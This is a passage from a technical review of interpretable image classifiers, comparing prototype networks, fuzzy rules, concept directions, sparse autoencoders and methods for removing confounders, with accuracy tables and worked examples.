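With this calculation, a patch can become more similar to an abnormal prototype yet provide less evidence of abnormality, which a reader would not expect from the words. For example, if each term's membership falls linearly to zero at the centre of the next term, a similarity of 0.5 is fully medium and contributes 0.50, while a similarity of 0.65 is only 62.5% medium and contributes 0.41.

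Vasilakakis and Iakovidis compared the rules with a linear probe on the same encodings. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal image scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. On images from a swallowed capsule camera, the rules scored 0.80 and the probe 0.83. On a second collection of endoscopy images, both scored 0.99. The gap was small when the model had been pretrained on similar medical images. In outlining polyps, it grew from about 0.02 to 0.07 on a 0-to-1 measure of overlap when the model had been pretrained on everyday photographs instead. The rules work well only if the latent space already separates the relevant kinds of tissue.

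For the capsule images, the system produced 35 rules with at most six conditions each. The rules are short enough to read, but a doctor can't tell from a name like "abnormal prototype 6" what the prototype represents. The doctor still has to interpret the nearest real patch, and a single picture is ambiguous. Some "abnormal" prototypes may even show healthy tissue, because in the two classification tasks every patch of an abnormal image is labeled abnormal, including the healthy tissue around a lesion.

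The researchers also used the rules to examine artificial images of polyps. One abnormal prototype was the closest match for 10% of the patches in real polyp images but for none in images generated by StyleGAN. This showed which kind of tissue the generator had failed to reproduce, which a single quality score would not. They suggest that people could also adjust the prototypes and terms without retraining the model, but they did not test this. They also leave to future work whether doctors can understand and use the rules.

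## Comparison with opaque learned representations

The medical model behind these fuzzy rules has an opaque representation. None of the 384 numbers in a patch's encoding has an assigned meaning, and the model has no built-in way of showing what any of them stands for. Most image classifiers are opaque in the same way. A typical one averages its patch encodings into a single list of numbers and computes each class score as a weighted sum of those numbers.

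Prototype networks usually contain an opaque encoder too. ProtoPNet's 49 patch encodings are no easier to interpret than an ordinary network's, and ProtoQuant takes its encoder unchanged from an ordinary classifier. A prototype network adds a step after the encoder that lets a person see what the encodings match. Ordinary networks lack this step, but researchers can look for concepts in them after training.

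### Accuracy with the same encoder

Measuring how much prototypes reduce accuracy requires comparing the same encoder with and without them, which published comparisons do not always do. Carretero and colleagues put ProtoPNet 5.0 percentage points below an ordinary ConvNeXt-Tiny network on the bird photographs and 1.7 points below it on photographs of cars. But their ProtoPNet scores, 79.2% and 86.1%, match those that *EPIC* (Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues, 2025) lists for a ProtoPNet with a different encoder, ResNet-34. An ordinary ResNet-34 scores 82.4% and 92.6% in the same list, which makes the gaps 3.2 points on birds and 6.5 on cars.

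Two papers from 2026 report results for the same encoder with and without prototypes. The table shows some of these results for the 200 bird species and for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Images | Encoder | Prototype method | Without prototypes (%) | With prototypes (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | ResNet-50 | ProtoQuant | 84.5 | 82.5 | −2.0 |
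| Birds | ConvNeXt-Tiny | ProtoQuant | 88.4 | 87.6 | −0.8 |
| Birds | DeiT-Small | ProtoQuant | 86.9 | 86.9 | 0.0 |
| Birds | ResNet-50 | OPAL | 72.6 | 80.8 | +8.2 |
| Birds | ConvNeXt-Tiny | OPAL | 84.2 | 85.6 | +1.4 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | ProtoQuant | 80.85 | 77.86 | −2.99 |
| ImageNet | ConvNeXt-Large | ProtoQuant | 84.14 | 82.87 | −1.27 |
| ImageNet | ViT-B/16 | ProtoQuant | 80.70 | 80.13 | −0.57 |

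Whether prototypes appear to help or harm accuracy depends largely on how well the researchers trained the plain network used for comparison. The plain ResNet-50 scores 84.5% on birds in one paper and 72.6% in the other, a bigger difference than prototypes make anywhere in the table. OPAL scores 80.8%, which is 8.2 points above the second baseline but 3.7 points below the first.

Carretero and colleagues trained the plain and OPAL versions of each network with the same settings for 30 passes through the data, but those settings may have suited OPAL better. Their plain ConvNeXt-Base scored 82.1% on birds, 2.1 points less than the smaller ConvNeXt-Tiny, which suggests that the plain networks could have been trained better. OPAL matched or beat the plain network in 39 of 45 combinations of encoder and dataset, but these results do not show that it would beat well-trained plain networks.

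The steps that tie a prototype to one place in the image can lower accuracy. When Carretero and colleagues changed a plain ConvNeXt-Tiny to keep each coordinate's highest value across all patches instead of its average, accuracy fell from 84.2% to 79.6% on birds and from 87.8% to 75.7% on cars. Making the coordinates compete at each patch, with no other change, lowered accuracy to 57.4% on birds and 48.9% on cars. OPAL uses both steps, but its fixed class anchors and the extra layer that leads to them make up for the loss.

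With a frozen encoder, the accuracy gap depends on how well the encoder already separates useful features. InfoDisent, an earlier method that also adds prototypes to a frozen encoder, scored 13 points less than the plain ResNet-50 on ImageNet but only 1.3 points less than the plain ConvNeXt-Large. Accuracy also depends on the number of prototypes. OPAL with one prototype per class was 1.04 points less accurate than the plain network, averaged over five datasets, but with three, five or ten it was 1.25 points more accurate on average. Adding more prototypes eventually stops helping. Janusz and colleagues got 87.67% on birds with 4,000 codebook vectors and 87.44% with 128,000. Prototypes reduce accuracy much more when the explanation must be short and the encoder has not been adapted for it, as the drop to 67.21% with ten vectors per species showed.

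### Directions for named concepts

Someone who wants to find a concept such as *horse* in an ordinary network can look for a direction in its latent space. A concept activation vector, a method that Been Kim and others introduced in 2018, gives such a direction. The person collects images with and without horses, encodes them all and trains a linear probe to tell the two groups apart. The probe's weights form a vector v, and its answer for an encoding z depends on the sign of

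z · v + b

where b is a constant. The further z lies in the direction of v, the more strongly the probe classifies the image as containing a horse.

A direction differs from a prototype in what it ignores. Suppose latent space has two coordinates, the direction for horses is (1, 0), and a prototype for horses lies at the point (1, 0):

| Encoding | Score along the direction | Distance from the prototype | Cosine similarity to the prototype |
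|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (5, 0) | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| (1, 3) | 1 | 3 | 0.32 |

The direction gives the second encoding the highest score, although that encoding is the farthest from the prototype. It gives the first and third encodings the same score because the second coordinate doesn't affect the result. A prototype network that measures distance uses every coordinate. One that uses cosine similarity, such as ProtoQuant, falls between the two because it discards only the encoding's length.

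A direction also has a name from the start, which can be misleading. A probe trained to recognise horses might learn to recognise fields instead, because horses often stand in them. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, tested for this problem on a ResNet-50 with 148 kinds of object. For each, they trained a probe on 50 images with the object and 50 without. They then collected 50 images that the probe had wrongly accepted as containing the object, and trained a second probe to recognise those.

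The second probes were trained without any examples of the object, but they detected it with 74% accuracy on average, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes and 50% for guessing. The average cosine similarity between the two probes' directions was 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the directions for *sink* and *toilet*, which often appear together. Some of the similarity between the two probes is expected, because the first was used to select the second's training images. The accuracy is stronger evidence because it was measured on separate test images.

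An accurate probe is therefore weak evidence that its direction represents the named concept. The named outputs of concept bottleneck models have the same problem, but Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues point out that researchers rarely examine a direction they named themselves. They also found that probes generally gave better directions when designed to account for an object's location in the image or to work regardless of it.

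### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers can also look for directions without choosing the concepts first. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions, d₁ to dₘ, and reconstructs each encoding from a few of them:

encoding ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Most of the coefficients z are zero. In a common version, the autoencoder computes all the coefficients, keeps a fixed number of the largest and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the dictionary to reduce the reconstruction error. A patch of a blue wing might be represented as 0.8 times a direction for blue plus 0.5 times a direction for wings.

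*Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana et al., 2025) describes k-means clustering as a special case of dictionary learning in which one coefficient is 1 and the rest are 0. A VQ-VAE uses its codebook in the same way. Sparse autoencoders need fewer vectors when concepts combine freely. To cover every combination of eight colours and 20 body parts, a codebook needs 160 vectors, while a sparse autoencoder could use 28 directions. Dictionary learning papers sometimes call these directions "prototypes" too.

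The dictionary a sparse autoencoder learns can depend heavily on the random seed. Fel and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on encodings from DINOv2, a large image encoder, and changed only the seed between runs. Even when they paired the directions from two runs to maximize similarity, the average cosine similarity was about 0.5. In one example, the second most important direction for rabbits in one run had no good match in the other, where the closest direction had a similarity of 0.58. A person who had worked out what each direction meant would have to redo much of that work after retraining. Prototypes do not necessarily avoid this problem, since the Neural Concept Binder's training runs also varied widely.

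Fel and colleagues read the average of 0.5 as a first sign that half the concepts survive a new run and the rest are new. But it could also mean that every direction changed by a moderate amount. Two runs can even capture the same information but divide it into different directions. In the first example of an encoder that mixes colour and shape, one run might find the directions b and t, and another might find b + t and b − t. Each direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 to its best match, but both pairs span the same plane.

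Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that individual directions that changed between runs had little effect on their own, but came from small groups of dimensions that reappeared in each run. Most of these directions responded to rare surface forms, which suggests that the models processed text, so the result may not hold for images.

To make the dictionary more stable, Fel and colleagues required each direction to be a weighted average of real encodings, or close to one. Their archetypal autoencoders produced much more similar dictionaries from run to run. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, object that these runs all started from the same dictionary, made of k-means cluster centres. They started an ordinary sparse autoencoder from the same dictionary and compared the results on DINOv2 encodings. In the table, a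 smaller distance means closer agreement between two runs.

| Sparse autoencoder | Starting dictionary | Distance between two runs | Reconstruction (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Random | 0.433 | 0.573 |
| Archetypal | Same in both runs | 0.243 | 0.542 |
| Ordinary | Same in both runs | 0.068 | 0.570 |

The improvement came from starting the runs with the same dictionary, and the archetypal constraint made the runs less similar. The images all showed rabbits, but Brzozowski and Chung repeated the test on encodings from a small language model, and the three autoencoders ranked in the same order for agreement. They did not vary the autoencoders' settings, so the constraint may help in other cases. If two runs start with the same dictionary and change it little, their agreement does not show that the data contain those concepts.

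They also found that cosine similarity can mislead when all encodings lie far from the origin in roughly the same direction, because any two directions built from them look alike. For example, (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98. Subtracting their average, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions. On the DINOv2 data, subtracting the average lowered the typical similarity between cluster centres from 0.30 to zero.

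There is less evidence about how many of these directions a person could name. In *Prototypes of the Mind*, Chen, Ahn and Tsao (2026) combine the two approaches by learning 1,000 prototypes from the encodings of DINOv3, DINOv2's successor, and describing each part of an image with the 128 prototypes that have the highest cosine similarity to it. Some prototypes clearly correspond to aeroplanes, zebras, tennis or crowds, but these are selected examples, and the researchers could use an extra clustering step to choose 20 consistent images for each. The examples therefore do not show what share of the 1,000 prototypes is this clear.

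In their experiment, the prototypes predicted people's brain responses to photographs better than the original encodings did, raising the average correlation across eight brain regions from 0.338 to 0.394. This improvement may come from the several extra trained layers that the new version has between the encoder and the prototypes, rather than from the prototypes themselves.

### Rearranging the last layer with EPIC

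The mixing encoder in the first section showed that a network can rearrange its coordinates without losing accuracy, as long as the next step reverses the change. EPIC uses this to make an ordinary classifier easier to inspect. It multiplies every patch encoding by an invertible matrix U and the final class weights by the inverse, U⁻¹. The two changes cancel, so every class score stays the same.

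For example, suppose a patch has the encoding (3, 4) and a class has the weights (2, 1). The patch contributes 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10 to the class. Let

U = [[0.8, −0.6], [0.6, 0.8]]

The encoding becomes (0, 5) and the weights become (1, 2), so the contribution is 1 × 0 + 2 × 5 = 10, as before. But now all the evidence is in one coordinate, or channel.

Borycki and colleagues call this property purity and define it as the channel's value divided by the length of the whole encoding. In the example, the second channel's purity rises from 4/5 to 5/5. To train U without changing the encoder, they find the training images that activate each channel most and adjust U to increase the channel's purity at the patch in each image where the channel is strongest. They reselect these images every two passes and reduce the number per channel from 100 to five. The final five are the channel's prototypes.

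EPIC has the same accuracy on ImageNet as the original network. For example, both reach 80.8% with a ResNet-50. Matching accuracy doesn't show whether the prototypes are meaningful, because any other invertible matrix would give the same result. EPIC works only if the network averages its patch encodings and then applies a single layer of weights.

An EPIC explanation shows the channels that contribute most to the predicted class, but these channels may not be enough to account for the prediction. EPIC sets negative channel values to zero when it ranks the channels, so a channel with a value of −2 and a class weight of −3 cannot appear in the explanation, even though it adds 6 to the class score.

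Borycki and colleagues tested whether people could use these explanations to catch mistakes, which the earlier studies of ProtoConcepts and ProtoTree did not. They recruited 60 participants for each dataset and gave each 20 questions. For each question, participants saw an image and an explanation and judged whether the network's answer was correct. The table shows how often they judged correctly for the bird photographs. The figures for ProtoPNet and for Grad-CAM, a kind of heat map, apparently come from other studies.

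| Explanation | When the network was right (%) | When the network was wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| EPIC | 61.1 | 29.4 |
| InfoDisent | 80.7 | 42.7 |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2 | 46.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.4 | 32.8 |

Participants accepted more than half of the wrong answers with all four kinds of explanation, so pictures of prototypes evidently do not stop people from trusting a wrong answer. If right and wrong answers were equally common, participants would judge about 45% of cases correctly with EPIC, 53% with Grad-CAM and 60% with ProtoPNet.

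In a second test, participants had to say which of two leading classes the network had chosen. With EPIC, they were right 55% of the time for birds and 57% for ImageNet, slightly better than guessing. Participants in the earlier ProtoConcepts test were right 62% of the time for birds.

### Typical and unusual explanations

*Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2023) uses prototypes to describe how a network reaches its answers. Its method, Prototypical Concept-based Explanations (PCX), first traces the class score for each training image back through the network, as PRP does for a prototype's activation. This gives each neuron in a chosen layer a relevance score. PCX treats each neuron as one concept, so the scores show which concepts the network used for that image.

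PCX then fits a mixture of Gaussian distributions to the lists for each class. The centre of each distribution is a prototype, which Dreyer and colleagues illustrate with the nearest training image. One prototype for flamingos represents photographs of them standing in water. If its relevance scores for feathers, red and water are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and a new photograph's are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, the network is relying less than usual on red and more than usual on water. PCX also calculates how likely the new list is under the class's distributions and can warn a person if it is unusual.

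PCX leaves the model's encoder, class weights and answers unchanged, so deleting one of its prototypes would only remove part of a description of the model.

The prototypes revealed faults in the network and its data. On ImageNet, the prototype for "carton" relied mainly on a Chinese watermark that covered many of the training images. A group of unusual examples showed cats sitting in cartons, and the network had learned to use the cats as evidence for cartons. Other prototypes revealed mislabeled images, such as tigers in the class "tiger cat".

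The watermark shows a limit of automatic warnings. If a network uses a confounder for most images in a class, using it is typical behaviour and PCX will not flag it, so somebody has to inspect the prototype itself. PCX also failed to flag a blurry photograph from an unrelated dataset as unusual for "Windsor tie", because many of the training images for that class were low-resolution and blur was part of its prototype.

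Dreyer and colleagues tested whether relevance scores were a good basis for the prototypes by sorting images into eight related animal classes. Across three networks, they classified 56% to 71% of images correctly with relevance scores but only 28% to 40% with the neurons' highest activations. Prototypes based on activations were more stable, with a similarity of over 99% when calculated from different parts of the data, compared with 91% to 96% for relevance scores. Stability alone is therefore a poor guide to usefulness, because a feature that all the classes share can be very stable without helping to tell them apart.

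### What each correction changes

Finding a confounder in an ordinary network leaves the problem of removing it. The available corrections act on different parts of the network:

| Correction | What it changes | What determines its precision | What else it may affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Potentially every weight | The new training images | Any answer |
| Rewriting a rule | The weights of one layer | The example of the concept | Features that resemble the example |
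| Suppressing a direction | The encoding of every image | Whether the direction stands for the concept alone | Concepts with similar directions |
| Deleting a prototype | The class weights that use it | Whether the prototype matches only the concept | Every class that uses it |

A correction has to remove the concept and leave everything else unchanged, so a test needs to measure both. *ESSI* (2026) does this for sparse autoencoders that remove objects from an image generator's pictures. One score measures whether the target object is gone, a second measures whether a classifier still recognises the other objects, and a third measures whether the pictures keep their style. Turning every picture into noise would give a perfect first score, and changing nothing would give the best possible second score, but the average of the two would be only about 50% in either case.

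Whether fine-tuning corrects a network's reliance on a confounder depends on the training images. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, a 2024 survey, uses the example of a network that distinguishes waterbirds from landbirds by their backgrounds. Further training on similar photographs would not discourage this, so the developer needs photographs of landbirds on water and waterbirds on land. The background would be a relevant feature if the task were to identify habitats, as the survey also points out, so no method can decide from the photographs alone what counts as a confounder.

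Rewriting a rule needs much less data. In *Editing a Classifier by Rewriting Its Prediction Rules* (2021), Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues edited a layer so that the network would treat one concept like another. To help it recognise vehicles on snow, for example, they could make it process snow as it already processed road. If W is the layer's weight matrix, k is the layer's input for snow and v is its output for road, the simplest edit of this kind is:

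new W = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (k · k)

Snow now produces exactly v. For any other input x, the output changes by (v − Wk) multiplied by (k · x) / (k · k), so the edit's precision depends on how well the layer separates snow from other materials. An input at right angles to k is unaffected, but if the ratio for white sand is 0.3, its output changes by 30% as much as snow's.

*Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025) describes a way to remove spurious concepts from the image encodings of CLIP, a model that encodes images and text in the same latent space. The method breaks an image's encoding down into concept directions, sets the coefficients of the spurious ones to zero and adds up the rest. It then assigns the image to the class whose written description has the most similar encoding.

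Side effects arise when directions overlap. Suppose the direction for water is (1, 0) and the direction for webbed feet is (0.6, 0.8). A duck on water is encoded as their sum, (1.6, 0.8). Setting the water coefficient to zero gives (0.6, 0.8), the encoding of a duck on land. A cruder method removes everything along the water direction, which gives (0, 0.8). The score for webbed feet is then 0.64 for every duck, whereas a duck on land scored 1 before the edit. Setting the coefficient to zero works better, but only if the directions are right. If the "water" direction came from a probe that had partly learned to recognise ducks, suppressing it would also remove evidence of ducks.

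Deleting a prototype has a more limited effect, and in ProtoPNet it mainly affects one species. Some concept bottlenecks offer less control. For example, the removal step in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* lets an expert keep or discard a concept only for the whole task, so it does not directly handle a background that is misleading for one class and useful for another. The distinction between a prototype and a direction is less clear in EPIC, where setting a channel to zero would suppress a direction in the original network and could change that network's answers.

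Donnelly and colleagues' experiment with coloured squares compared several corrections on the same confounder, but all of them were for prototype networks. No study appears to have directly compared deleting a prototype with suppressing a direction. ProtoQuant would suit this test because its encoder is frozen. Researchers could delete the prototypes that match a blue square in one condition, and in the other suppress a direction for the square before the network compares patches with prototypes. Suppression might also stop a wing prototype from responding to a nearby square, which deletion cannot do. But if the direction for the square overlapped with the one for blue feathers, suppressing it could make the network worse at recognising blue jays.
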